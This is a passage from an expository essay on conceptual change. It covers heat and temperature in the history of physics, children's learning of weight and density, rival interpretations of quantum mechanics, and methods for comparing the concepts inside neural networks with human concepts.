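where $k$ is a constant. Classical thermodynamics had included a strict law that heat never passes by itself from a colder body to a hotter one. In the kinetic theory it occasionally does, by chance. Feyerabend argued that the law was part of what "temperature" had meant, and that the kinetic theory contains no quantity that obeys it. In a passage that Norton quotes, he concludes that the two theories have "two incommensurable concepts" of temperature.

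Norton replies that both theories use "temperature" for whatever determines whether two bodies will stay as they are when they touch, which they will do if and only if their temperatures are equal. In the newer theory a body's energy fluctuates around an average, but for a litre of air the typical fluctuation is only a few parts in a trillion. He adds that equating temperature with average molecular energy works only in special cases, since heat radiation has a temperature too. On his more general definition, there is no closely related quantity that the older physicists might have meant instead.

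Newton's "mass" could refer to any of several quantities in relativity, and the Florentine "degree of heat" could refer to either of the two quantities Black distinguished, heat and temperature. But the kinetic theory has only one quantity that "thermodynamic temperature" could refer to, so the older physicists seem to have been referring to that quantity. They were wrong to think that heat never flows from cold to hot.

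### Weight and density in children

Smith, Carey and Wiser tested 78 children aged 3 to 9 in Massachusetts to see whether they had a single, undivided concept of weight and density. First they checked that the children could tell weight from size. In one task a toy alligator lived under a foam bridge, and the children predicted which blocks would squash it. The children made no more mistakes when a block's size was misleading, so they were not simply calling big things heavy.

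The experimenters then taught the children that steel is heavier than aluminium for its size, and had them practise sorting pieces into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family". They covered ten new pieces in yellow paper so that nobody could see the metal. Some large aluminium pieces weighed more than some small steel ones, and a child who went by weight alone would put those in the wrong family. Most of the children sorted in one of three ways:

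| Age | By weight | By weight for size | A mixture | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 61% | 11% | 6% | 22% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 28% | 22% | 50% | 0% |
| 6–7 | 0% | 42% | 58% | 0% |
| 8–9 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the youngest children had no concept of density. Children from about 5 to 7 had a single concept that included both "heavy" and "heavy for its size", and by 8 or 9 most had two concepts. The two oldest groups had only 12 children each, so 25 per cent of either group is three children.

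The mixed sorting could also occur if children have both concepts but sometimes fail to work out whether a small block is heavy enough to be steel. The oldest group's results show that this can happen. When these children could see the metals and wood and were asked which object was made of "a heavier kind of stuff", three-quarters of them got everything right. When they had to say which of two covered blocks was steel, only a third got both pairs right. They evidently had the distinction but could not always use it, and the same may be true of some of the five-year-olds.

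Older children still have trouble with weight. TERC, an American education research organisation, asked third-graders, aged about 8, about a piece of clay too small to see. Only 7 per cent of the younger children said it would both take up space and have weight. They find heat no easier. Clough and Driver interviewed 84 students in three age groups and found that many of the younger children's ideas about heat and temperature were still common among the older ones.

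### Learning the formula first

A learner with one concept cannot acquire the two new ones just by reading their definitions, because the definitions use words that the learner will misunderstand. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, Carey (2011) proposes that people overcome this by learning a placeholder structure, a set of symbols whose relations to one another they know before they know what the symbols stand for. For example, small children learn to recite "one, two, three, four" when the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". Carey calls the process Quinian bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

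For density the placeholder is a formula:

$$D = \frac{W}{V}.$$

A child who can divide understands that one quantity equals another divided by a third, but takes $W$ to be how heavy a thing feels and has no meaning for $D$. Many children are sure that a grain of rice weighs nothing. Carol Smith's teaching programme, which Carey describes, shows them that 50 grains do have a weight, so one grain cannot weigh zero. Pupils also weigh a fingerprint and a signature on a very sensitive balance. These exercises give them a new concept of weight as something every bit of matter has, whether or not anybody can feel it.

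Pupils then work with pictures of boxes containing evenly spaced dots. The number of boxes stands for volume, the number of dots for weight, and the number of dots per box for density. An object with 12 dots in four boxes is heavier than one with 10 dots in two boxes, but it has three dots per box and the other has five. Pupils can see that the lighter object is denser before they can explain it. They then use the pictures to predict which objects will float, by a rule they could not have stated while they had only one concept.

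TERC tested a programme of this kind in grades 3 to 5. In its *Inferring material composition from weight and size*, children had to work out what a small covered cylinder was made of by comparing it with larger ones of known metals. Those who had followed the programme were more likely than a control group to stack three small cylinders to match the size of a large one before comparing weights. This is good evidence that they had begun to allow for size, though they had also had more practice with such materials. Wiser (2012), in *Use of History of Science to Understand and Remedy Students' Misconceptions*, recommends computer models for teaching heat and temperature too. Dots could represent units of heat, and how closely they are packed could represent temperature, but the model would have to change to show melting, when heat is added and the temperature stays the same.

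The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a really new concept this way, because learning means testing a hypothesis, and a person must already have the concept to state the hypothesis. He could say that density just combines weight, volume and division. Carey agrees that the formula combines them, but she replies that the child's "weight" is not yet the weight in the formula, so the child has to change that concept while building the concept of density. This is a fair reply for density, since the lesson with the rice would otherwise be unnecessary.

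Thermometers may have helped early physicists learn what temperature is, as the formula helps a pupil. Norsen (2010), in *Scientific Cumulativity and Conceptual Change*, argues that the first users thought they were measuring how warm things feel. Then the readings conflicted with what they felt. In 1615 Galileo's friend Sagredo found that well water is warmer in summer than in winter, though it feels colder in summer. Norsen thinks people formed the concept of temperature by resolving such conflicts, after they had an instrument that measured it. If so, people might begin to learn a machine's concept from a reading they can't yet interpret.

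### Theories or fragments

Andrea diSessa, who studies how people learn physics, doubts that beginners have a theory to replace. He thinks they have many small, loosely connected ideas, such as "more effort produces more effect", which come to mind in different situations. On this view, learning physics mostly means reorganising these ideas and learning when each applies. In 2004 he and two colleagues repeated part of a study that had credited children with a few consistent notions of force, and found much less consistency. He also complains that researchers like Carey seldom record how a student's thinking changes from moment to moment.

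Carey's main evidence that children hold theories is that a child who gives the old answer in one task tends to give it in many others, including tasks on weight, volume and what counts as matter. But some of her own group's results suggest that a child's idea can come and go with the last block handled, which fits diSessa's fragments better than a theory. Children with mixed sorting patterns were more likely to place a misleading block correctly if they had recently handled a block of similar size in the other metal. On average, they had handled that block 1.8 turns earlier when they were right and 3.1 turns earlier when they were wrong.

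Both could be true of different people. The Experimenters wrote down their results and argued about them for ten years, which would tend to make their ideas more consistent than a five-year-old's. But if diSessa is right about most people, a translator cannot learn an asker's whole theory, as Kuhn learned Aristotle's, and then answer within it. The same person might use "heat" to mean temperature when talking about an oven and amount when talking about a fuel bill.

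Learning the new concepts does not seem to erase the old ones. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked university students to judge scientific statements as true or false as quickly as they could. Some statements agreed with both science and untaught intuition, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth". Others had a similar form, but science and intuition disagreed about them, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Students were slower and less accurate on the second type in all ten subjects tested, including thermodynamics. In 2016 Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington reported finding the same delay in people in their sixties, more than four decades after they would have learned the science.

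Either a whole theory or a few persistent fragments could cause the delay, so it doesn't favor Carey's account or diSessa's. It does suggest that even people who know Black's distinction well need effort to maintain it, and may lose it when they hurry.

### Which has more heat, the spark or the bath?

Suppose one of the Experimenters asks this about a warm bath and a glowing speck of iron from a grindstone. The bath holds 150 litres of water at 40 °C. The speck weighs a tenth of a milligram and is at 1,200 °C.

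"The spark" is the right answer if the question is about temperature. But the Experimenter also thinks of heat as what produces effects such as melting, and so might expect the spark to melt more ice than the bath. In cooling to 0 °C, the spark would melt about a fifth of a milligram of ice, while the bath would melt about 75 kilograms. Answering "the bath" would be just as misleading to someone who wanted to light a fire.

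The Experimenter had only one quantity, so could not clear this up by saying which one the question was about. A better answer would describe tests they could both try: "The spark will light dry tinder, but the bath never will, however big you make it. The bath will melt a cartload of snow, but the spark will hardly melt a flake. You measure the first kind of strength with your thermometer and the second by weighing the ice that melts."

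## Quantum mechanics, accurate predictions without an agreed description

Physicists have used quantum mechanics for about a century without agreeing on what it describes. Black could have told the Florentine Experimenters which two quantities their one word covered, but no later theory has settled the question for physicists today.

### One atom and a magnet

A silver atom behaves like a tiny magnet because of the spin of its outermost electron. When physicists send a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, the field deflects them and they land in two spots. Ordinary magnets pointing in every direction would land in a continuous smear. If the magnet producing the field is upright, each atom goes either up or down, and if it is on its side, each goes either right or left.

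Suppose a physicist keeps only the atoms that went up, and sends them through a second magnet tilted by an angle $\theta$. Quantum mechanics gives these atoms a state,

$$|\psi\rangle = \cos\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|+\rangle + \sin\tfrac{\theta}{2}\,|-\rangle,$$

where $|+\rangle$ is the state of an atom that is certain to go up along the tilted direction, and $|-\rangle$ that of one certain to go down. The numbers in front are amplitudes. By the Born rule, the probability of a result is the square of its amplitude, so

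$$P(+) = \cos^2\tfrac{\theta}{2} = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}.$$

This probability is 1 when the second magnet is also upright, about 0.85 at 45°, and 0.5 at 90°. After an atom goes right in a sideways magnet, it has an even chance of going down in a third, upright magnet, although it went up in the first.

None of this rules out the everyday description, in which each atom already has a definite value for every angle. Each atom could carry a hidden number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the atoms, and go up at angle $\theta$ whenever its number is below $\cos^2(\theta/2)$. This would reproduce the probabilities, and it would also account for the third magnet if each magnet gave the atom a new number and a new direction from which to measure the angle.

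### Bell's test and the limit of 2

In 1964 John Bell, a physicist from Northern Ireland, proved that no explanation of this kind works for pairs of particles, unless something done to one can affect the other at a distance. Physicists can prepare two particles so that measuring them with magnets at the same angle always gives opposite results. This could happen because the particles left their source with opposite values. Bell considered magnets set at different angles.

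Write $+1$ for up and $-1$ for down. If the first particle gives $+1$, the second behaves like one prepared to give $-1$ at that angle. With its magnet tilted by a further $\theta$, it gives $+1$ with probability $(1-\cos\theta)/2$. Multiplying the two results for each pair and averaging gives

$$E = -\cos\theta.$$

The usual version of the test is called CHSH, after John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who published it in 1969. One experimenter chooses at random between two angles, $a$ and $a'$, and a distant one chooses between $b$ and $b'$. Suppose that each pair carries definite values $A$, $A'$, $B$ and $B'$ for these angles, each of them $+1$ or $-1$. Then

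$$A(B+B') + A'(B-B') = \pm 2,$$

because one bracket is always 0 and the other is $2$ or $-2$. An average of such numbers can't lie outside that range, so

$$S = E(a,b)+E(a,b')+E(a',b)-E(a',b')$$

has to lie between $-2$ and 2. The argument needs all four values to exist at once, including those for angles nobody chose, as *A game-theoretic probability approach to loopholes in CHSH experiments* (2026) points out.

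Now set $a'$, $b$, $a$ and $b'$ at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. Three of the four combinations differ by 45° and the last by 135°, so quantum mechanics predicts

$$S = -3\cos 45° + \cos 135° = -2\sqrt{2} \approx -2.83.$$

The sign depends only on how the results are labelled. The size, 2.83, is over the limit and is the most that any quantum state can give, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell’s Theorem* (2004).

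Experiments since the 1970s have nearly all agreed with quantum mechanics, but for decades each had a loophole. Either a signal had time to pass between the two sides, or the detectors missed so many particles that those detected might not have been typical. Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, closed both loopholes at once. They used electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart, a distance light takes 4.27 microseconds to cover, and finished choosing the settings and reading the spins within that time. They also counted every trial for which the pair was ready. Over 220 hours, 245 trials gave $S = 2.42 \pm 0.20$.

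With so few trials, the result was not overwhelming. On the most cautious analysis, local definite values could have produced a violation that large with a probability of up to 4 per cent. But other groups have since found violations with quite different equipment. Storz, Schär and colleagues (2023), in *Loophole-free Bell inequality violation with superconducting circuits*, used electrical circuits instead of particles. *Violation of Bell Inequality with Time-Energy Entangled Photons* (2026) reports a violation of 4.3 standard deviations over 10.2 kilometres of open air.

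Bell later derived the same limit without assuming definite values. His proof assumes that whatever the particles bring from their source explains why their results are correlated, and that neither magnet's setting affects the other side. It also assumes that each measurement has only one result, and that the experimenters' choices are independent of the state of the pair. Every description of the quantum world has to give up at least one of these assumptions.

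### What the Kochen–Specker theorem adds

Bell's test needs two distant particles and statistics from many runs. In 1967, Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker proved, without using statistics, that even a single system can't have definite values for all its measurements if each value must stay the same whichever other measurements are made with it. Their proof applies only to systems where some measurement has at least three possible results. The spin of a silver atom has only two, which is why the hidden-number explanation could work for it.

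The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Kochen-Specker Theorem* gives a short proof, by Adán Cabello and colleagues, for a system with four possible results. It uses 18 yes-or-no properties arranged in nine groups of four, with each property in two groups. Physicists can measure the properties in a group together, and each time exactly one of the four comes out "yes".

If every property already has its answer, each of the nine groups contains one "yes", so counting group by group gives nine. But each property with the answer "yes" appears in two groups, so the count must be even. No assignment of answers can satisfy both conditions. For measurements with three possible results, Linköping University's *Really short introduction to the Kochen-Specker paradox* shows a set of 33 directions in ordinary space, found by Asher Peres, that leads to a similar contradiction.

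So a measurement can't always reveal a value that was there regardless of how anyone measured it. Anyone who wants to keep definite values has to accept that the result for one property can depend on which others are measured with it. By contrast, we don't expect a diamond's weight to depend on whether we also check its colour.

### The interpretations as rival translations

The equation that governs quantum states, Schrödinger's equation, applies to magnets and dials as well as to atoms. Suppose an atom prepared "up" enters a sideways magnet with a dial that shows R for right and L for left. The equation gives the combined state

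$$\frac{|\text{right}\rangle|R\rangle + |\text{left}\rangle|L\rangle}{\sqrt{2}},$$

in which the dial has both readings. A physicist who looks sees only one. The interpretations are attempts to say what this formula means, in terms of a world that somebody could describe.

On Copenhagen views, the quantum state gives probabilities for what a measurement will show, then collapses to match the single result when the measurement happens. Some supporters treat the collapse as a physical event, and others as a change in what we can predict.

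The many-worlds interpretation, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, has no collapse. Both parts of the formula describe real outcomes, so one physicist reads R and another reads L. Supporters of this interpretation can take the equation literally in every case, but they must explain what it means to call a result 85 per cent probable when every result is certain to happen.

In pilot-wave theory, which Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s and David Bohm revived in 1952, the wave guides particles that always have positions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Kochen-Specker Theorem*, position is the only basic property that has a definite value at all times. Spin is not a property of the particle. An atom prepared "up" that enters a sideways magnet in the right-hand half of the beam will leave to the right. If somebody reverses the field, so that atoms with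 spin "right" leave to the left, the same atom will still leave to the right, and the physicist will record "left". Kochen and Specker's argument does not rule out the theory, because the recorded spin depends on the magnet as well as the atom. Bell's argument does not rule it out either, because the setting of one magnet can affect the motion of a distant particle.

Collapse theories change the equation. In the version that Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published in 1986, each particle collapses at random, on average about once in 300 million years. The dial contains so many particles that one of them collapses almost at once, which makes the rest of the dial collapse too.

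QBists hold that a quantum state expresses one person's degrees of belief about what that person will experience, and that the Born rule helps keep those beliefs consistent. In *Quantum Measurement without Ontology*, Healey (2026) objects that their version of the rule makes sense only for systems whose states need finitely many dimensions, whereas physicists also apply the rule to systems that need infinitely many. He thinks quantum theory gives good advice about how to describe the world and what to expect of it, but does not itself describe the world. Unlike the QBists, he thinks some of this advice is objectively correct.

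| | What it keeps of ordinary talk | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen views | A measurement has one result, which anyone can report | Saying what a particle was like apart from measurement |
| Many worlds | The world goes on in the same way whether or not anyone measures it | A measurement has one result |
| Pilot waves | Every particle is always somewhere | Spin belongs to the particle, and distant things can't affect it instantly |
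| Collapse theories | Tables and dials are in one place, whether or not anyone looks | Small things have definite positions, and the standard equation is exact |
| QBism | People have experiences and bet on what comes next | The state describes the particle |

Not everyone agrees that all of these are translations of one theory. Sienicki and Sienicki (2025), in *Notes on Crowther and the "Interpretation" of Quantum Mechanics*, report the philosopher Karen Crowther's view that an interpretation, strictly speaking, adds nothing to the theory. On her view, pilot waves and collapses would belong to rival theories. Physicists mostly use the word "interpretation" more loosely.

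### What physicists said in 2025

For the theory's centenary, the journal *Nature* emailed 15,582 physicists, and 1,101 of them answered its survey, a response rate of 7 per cent. Gizmodo's *Survey of 1,000 Experts Shows Quantum Physicists Still Can’t Agree on Anything* (2025) gives the main results. Another poll, by the American Physical Society's *Physics Magazine*, got 1,675 responses that summer, which Afshordi, Halper and colleagues (2026), in *Big Mysteries Survey*, analyse. The two can be compared on four views:

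| | *Nature* | *Physics Magazine* |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% | 35.7% |
| Information-based views | 17% | 9.2% (QBism only) |
| Many worlds | 15% | 11.0% |
| Pilot waves | 7% | 5.8% |

*Physics Magazine* asked which interpretation was most likely to be correct and defined each in a line, whereas *Nature* asked which one people favoured and how far they believed in it. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) reports that only 24 per cent of *Nature*'s respondents called their favourite correct, and most of the others called it adequate or a useful tool. More than half of those who chose Copenhagen were not very confident in their answer. So the 36 per cent who chose it cannot all be counted as believing that measurement causes collapse.

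The Quantum Insider's *A Century Into Quantum Mechanics, Physicists Still Can’t Agree What It Means* (2025) reports that *Nature* also asked whether the wavefunction, another name for the state, is physically real or just a tool for calculating. The philosopher Tim Maudlin told Gizmodo that some of the survey's categories were misleading and led people to contradict themselves without noticing. He concluded that physicists have not thought clearly about these questions. We can't tell from the survey whether the contradictions come from unclear thinking, poorly drawn options, or both.

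Neither poll was a random sample, and the results depend heavily on who answers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a 2013 poll at a conference on quantum theory without observers, where 63 per cent of 76 people chose pilot waves and 4 per cent chose Copenhagen. The polls do show that the disagreement is real and has lasted. In the *Nature* survey, 86 per cent of respondents saw value in a physical interpretation of the mathematics, and 75 per cent expected a more complete theory to replace quantum mechanics eventually.

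### Bohr's classical terms and what decoherence explains

Niels Bohr, whose institute gave the Copenhagen view its name, held that physicists must state experimental results in classical terms, however strange the things they study. Experimenters must be able to tell other people what they did and what happened, and Bohr thought the only language for this was everyday language refined by classical physics. That language can describe both an upright magnet and a sideways one, but nobody can use both magnets on one atom at the same time, so Bohr saw no need to fit their results into a single picture of the atom.

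Bohr expected classical words to stay in use for good, but only for reporting results, which is nearly the opposite of what happened to "phlogiston". This is a reasonable description of how physicists work, but it doesn't explain why classical words succeed in describing magnets and dials, which are themselves made of atoms. Bohr also gave no rule for where the classical part of an experiment begins.

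Physicists have since found much of the explanation in decoherence, the effect of a thing's surroundings on its quantum state. An atom prepared "up" is, in sideways terms, equal parts right and left. It is not simply one or the other, because an upright magnet sends it up every time, whereas atoms that were each either right or left would go up only half the time. Now let something nearby respond differently to the two parts, and let $r$ measure how alike its two responses are, from 1 if they are identical to 0 if they are perfectly distinguishable. The probability of going up falls to

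$$P(\text{up}) = \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

After $N$ such encounters, $r$ becomes $r^N$. Even if each encounter barely distinguishes the two parts, with $r = 0.99$, $r^N$ falls to about 0.00004 after a thousand encounters. The atom then goes up almost exactly half the time, just like one that was either right or left all along.

Air molecules and light constantly strike a dial in a lit room and bounce off differently depending on where its needle is. Any sign that the needle was in two places therefore disappears far too quickly for anybody to detect, and the description "the needle points to R" works as well as it did before 1925. The same is true of a diamond on a pedestal, but an atom in a good vacuum can avoid these collisions.

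Decoherence doesn't explain why a physicist sees R and not L. The full state still contains both readings, along with the air molecules that have bounced off each. Supporters of many worlds treat the two parts as separate branches, while others add a collapse or a particle to select one. Healey uses decoherence to decide when it makes sense to claim that a measurement had a result, although he notes that decoherence in the model is "neither perfect nor final".

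### Too many descriptions and no agreed test

Ptolemy's astronomers lacked a word for what Copernicus meant by "planet". Physicists describing an atom between measurements have the opposite problem, because they have several descriptions that each fit the predictions but cannot all be true. This resembles Quine's worry that too many translations would fit, except that these descriptions disagree about atoms and not only about words. For example, the atom was in one half of the beam before anybody looked if pilot-wave theory is right, but in neither half alone if a collapse theory is right.

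Collapse theories can be tested against quantum mechanics because they predict small departures from it. Experiments have ruled out some versions and could in principle confirm one. The other interpretations, in their standard forms, predict the same results, so people argue for them on grounds such as simplicity or agreement with relativity. Physicists weigh these grounds differently, much as Kuhn said they would. Sienicki and Sienicki add, in Kuhnian terms, that the argument has never become a crisis because research can go on successfully without an agreed picture of what the theory is about.

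An AI model could be in the same situation as these physicists. Suppose a predictor forecasts every spin experiment perfectly, and researchers find only amplitudes and the Born rule inside it. A reporter that gave the atom's position before the measurement would be adding something the predictor does not contain. Better labels would not help, because the physicists who supplied them would disagree. Researchers might instead find that the predictor tracks a position for every particle, as a pilot-wave calculation does. That would show how the predictor makes its forecasts, but it would be poor evidence that atoms really have such positions, because a predictor without them could forecast just as well.

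The vault's owner is better off, because after decoherence every one of these interpretations allows an ordinary answer about whether the diamond is on the pedestal, even if a supporter of many worlds would take that answer to apply only to this branch.

### What was the particle's spin before we measured it?

Suppose a vertical magnet deflects an atom up, and a horizontal magnet then deflects it right. Did the atom's spin already point right before it reached the second magnet?

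Someone with a Copenhagen view might answer, "No. Its spin was up, in the sense that another upright magnet would certainly have sent it up. It had no sideways spin until you measured one."

A supporter of pilot waves would say, "The particle never had a spin of its own. It went right because it was already in the right-hand half of the beam. If you had reversed the magnet's field, it would still have gone right, but you would have said its spin was left."

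A supporter of many worlds would say, "It was up, which is the same as being equal parts right and left. Both parts still exist. You are in the branch where it went right, and in another branch someone with all your memories up to that moment recorded 'left'."

All three would give the next atom prepared in this way an even chance of going right.

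## Comparing the concepts of neural networks with human concepts

Historians have to work out what Priestley meant from what he wrote, but researchers can read every number inside a neural network. Researchers still have to say what would make a pattern of those numbers the same concept as a pattern in another network, or the same as a person's concept. Philosophers were arguing about this in the 1990s, when the networks had only a few units.

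### Concepts as positions in a space

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, counting some more heavily than others, and passes on a result called its activation. If a layer has three units, its state is three numbers, which we can plot as a point in three-dimensional space. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in such a space, and that similar concepts lie close together. In his example of a space for faces, the axes are properties such as the width of the nose. He thought people use at least twenty such properties.

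Churchland also applied the idea to science. According to *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a Japanese article on his view of theories, he thought of a theory as an activation space shaped by learning. For example, one person could have a Ptolemaic space of heavenly bodies and another a Copernican one.

In 1992 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that two such spaces have no axes in common. Your network may have more units than mine, and even if the numbers match, your first unit may respond to something different from mine. We could line up the axes if we knew what each one meant, but Fodor and Lepore thought that working out those meanings was "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

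### Comparing distances instead of axes

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that we can ignore the axes and compare the distances between concepts. Suppose that network A has two units, network B has three, and they represent three concepts like this:

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0, 0) | (0, 8, 0) |
| Dog | (3, 0) | (6, 14, 3) |
| Chair | (0, 4) | (4, 0, 8) |

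The coordinates have nothing obvious in common. But in A the distance from cat to dog is 3, from cat to chair 4, and from dog to chair 5. In B the distance from cat to dog is

$$\sqrt{6^2 + 6^2 + 3^2} = 9,$$

and the other two distances are 12 and 15. Every distance in B is three times the one in A, so the two sets of distances have a correlation of 1, the highest possible. If a third network had distances of 5, 4 and 3, its correlation with A would be −1. For $m$ concepts there are $m(m-1)/2$ distances to compare, and neither the number of units nor the meaning of any axis matters.

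Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Most of the networks received measurements of the light at several wavelengths, but in different codes, such as decimals or binary digits. After training, networks that used different codes had correlations above 0.8 with each other. In a second experiment, networks with 3 to 10 units in the middle layer had an average correlation of 0.93 with others trained on the same code. The correlation between the middle layer and the light measurements was only about 0.23, so the networks were not just copying their inputs.

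One group of networks received no information about the light, only each sample's serial number in a list that happened to be sorted by colour. In the second experiment, these networks had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those that received light measurements. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this mainly to shorter training. But the networks within each group agreed closely with one another, so it seems at least as likely that the two groups had arranged the colours differently, since a serial number carries little information about which purples look almost blue. If so, two networks can learn the same five labels and still have rather different concepts.

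This method works only if we know which point stands for "cat" in each network. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tried to match concepts without knowing this. In the example above, "cat" is the point where the two shorter sides of the triangle meet in both networks, so we could match the points even if nobody had labelled them. If all three sides were equal, any matching would fit. Their program looks for the matching that best preserves the similarities within each system, and in simulations it did better when it was also given some outside information. They present the program as an answer to a view they attribute to Kuhn, that a modern chemist can understand "phlogiston" only by absorbing the whole theory it came from.

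### Close is not the same

Churchland called Laakso and Cottrell's work "a decisive answer". Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that the work compares the wrong things. An axis in a network's space is the activation of a unit, whereas an axis in a space of meanings would be a property, such as being heavy. Similarity between the states of two brains does not show that they are thinking similar thoughts, unless somebody can explain why similar states should result in similar thoughts.

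They imagine a person who classifies things only as hard or soft, black or white, and heavy or light. A second person uses those three scales and a fourth, for how alive a thing is, and believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The two agree about rocks on every scale they share, but it would be odd to say that they have the same concept of a rock. This is an objection to Churchland's suggestion to compare the part of the larger space that matches the smaller one. It is a weaker objection to comparing all the distances, because the second person's rocks would then lie unusually close to animals, which would lower the correlation. The size of the drop would depend on how many of the things compared were animals.

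Fodor and Lepore have a better argument against settling for similarity. Imitation diamonds are made to resemble diamonds, but a buyer who wants a diamond does not want an imitation. The vault's owner would likewise object to a concept that was very close to "diamond" but also covered good fakes.

Neuroscientists now compare brains with artificial networks using representational similarity analysis, a method much like Laakso and Cottrell's. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that researchers draw the wrong conclusions from it about how the systems work, and that this has led to contradictory findings about vision. For example, if every photograph of a dog shows grass and every photograph of a cat shows carpet, a network that responds only to the background will have much the same distances between its representations of the photographs as one that responds to the animal. Brown and Farivar,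 in *The topology of representational geometry*, add that comparing distances pair by pair can miss the overall shape of a space. There are many rival measures, and The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* argues that researchers have yet to settle what it means for two systems to be alike.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which modern neural networks are converging on the same way of representing things. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tested a stronger version for models that process text. They conjectured that models trained for the same purpose end up so alike that it is possible to learn to translate between their representations without any matched examples.

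Jha and colleagues used models that turn a passage of text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Two unrelated models give the same passage quite different lists. The cosine similarity between these lists, a standard measure that is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, was about 0. Jha and colleagues built their translator from a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other, so it could not learn in the obvious way, from pairs of embeddings of the same passage.

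Their system, vec2vec, learns a translation $F_1$ from the first model to the second and a translation $F_2$ back again. It has to meet several demands at once. A round trip should end where it began, so that

$$F_2(F_1(x)) \approx x.$$

Translated embeddings should be indistinguishable from genuine ones to another network trained to tell them apart. Passages should also keep their relations to one another, so that two that were close before translation are close afterwards. This last requirement turns a comparison like Laakso and Cottrell's into a training goal. With either this requirement or the round trip removed, the translator performed at about chance level.

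To test a translator, they gave it the embedding of a new passage and checked whether the result was closer to the right embedding from the other model than to any other candidate. The scores varied a great deal with the kind of text:

| Test | Candidates | Correct matches, depending on the pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Text like that used in training | 8,192 | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 800 | 53–100% |
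| Medical records | 8,192 | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 8,192 | 0–72% |

These figures leave out pairs of models built on the same underlying network, which matched almost perfectly on familiar text without translation.

Guessing would succeed once in 8,192 tries, so the first row is strong evidence that these models arrange familiar text in much the same way. Linking "diamond" to eggs, as in c.trout's scrambled dictionaries, would disturb the distances, because passages about eggs lie near passages about hens and breakfast. Few scrambled dictionaries would fit with enough text, but the amount needed is large. For one pair of models, the translator got 81 per cent right with 50,000 embeddings from the first model and only 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

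The medical records show that a translation can be close to the right answer and still be wrong. For the pair that did worst, the translated records had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the right answer, almost the same as the 0.83 for familiar text. Yet they matched the right record 1 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for familiar passages. This is probably because medical records are so alike that a slightly inaccurate translation is usually closer to another person's record.

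Jha and colleagues are more hopeful, and take the same records as evidence that the shared space is universal. They used the translated embeddings to guess patients' diseases, and report that this worked for concepts like "alveolar periostitis", a term that never occurs in the translator's training data. But translation between models built on different networks lost most of the medical meaning. Ten guesses from the translated embeddings included a correct disease for only 9 to 36 per cent of the records, compared with 76 to 100 per cent for ten guesses from a single model's own embeddings.

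### Alien concepts

Everything so far compares one network with another. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask about networks and people. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by finding out what happens inside it. Write $C_M$ for the machine's concepts and $C_H$ for the human's. Some machine concepts are missing from $C_H$ only because nobody has explained them yet. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but which people cannot understand:

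$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H.$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe alien concepts as ones that nobody can effectively translate into human terms, as if the two descriptions were equivalent. Kuhn would have disagreed, because he learned Aristotle's "motion" without being able to translate it. A concept is alien in the more worrying sense only if people could not learn it even with good teaching, whether or not they have a word for it now.

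The definition also treats each concept as either shared or not. That suits a case like "phlogiston", but it is hard to say whether Newton and Einstein shared the concept of mass. If a machine's concept of "diamond" matched ours for every stone except a few fakes, it would be just as hard to classify.

Researchers have to show that a network has a concept before they ask whether the concept is alien. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests for this from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain pattern of activations represents the presence of a diamond on a pedestal. First, the pattern should carry information about whether the diamond is there. Second, the network should use that information, so removing it should make the network's predictions worse. Third, it should be possible for the pattern to be wrong, so inserting it when the pedestal is empty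 should lead the network to treat the pedestal as if it held a diamond. A correlation between distances is evidence only about the first test, so it can be high even if the network never uses the concept.

They mainly claim that interpretability depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of systems of a certain kind. They hope that advanced neural networks are of this kind. The weak form is only that people can understand most of the important behaviour. They think that interpretability will fail if the weak form is false, but they offer no argument that it is true and leave open how to measure "most".

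Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, and perhaps any mind that can explain things can likewise understand whatever another such mind understands, given enough time and good notes. The analogy seems weak, because simulating something is different from understanding it. A person could work through every multiplication in a network by hand and still not know why it gave its answer. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, researchers already know the arithmetic exactly.

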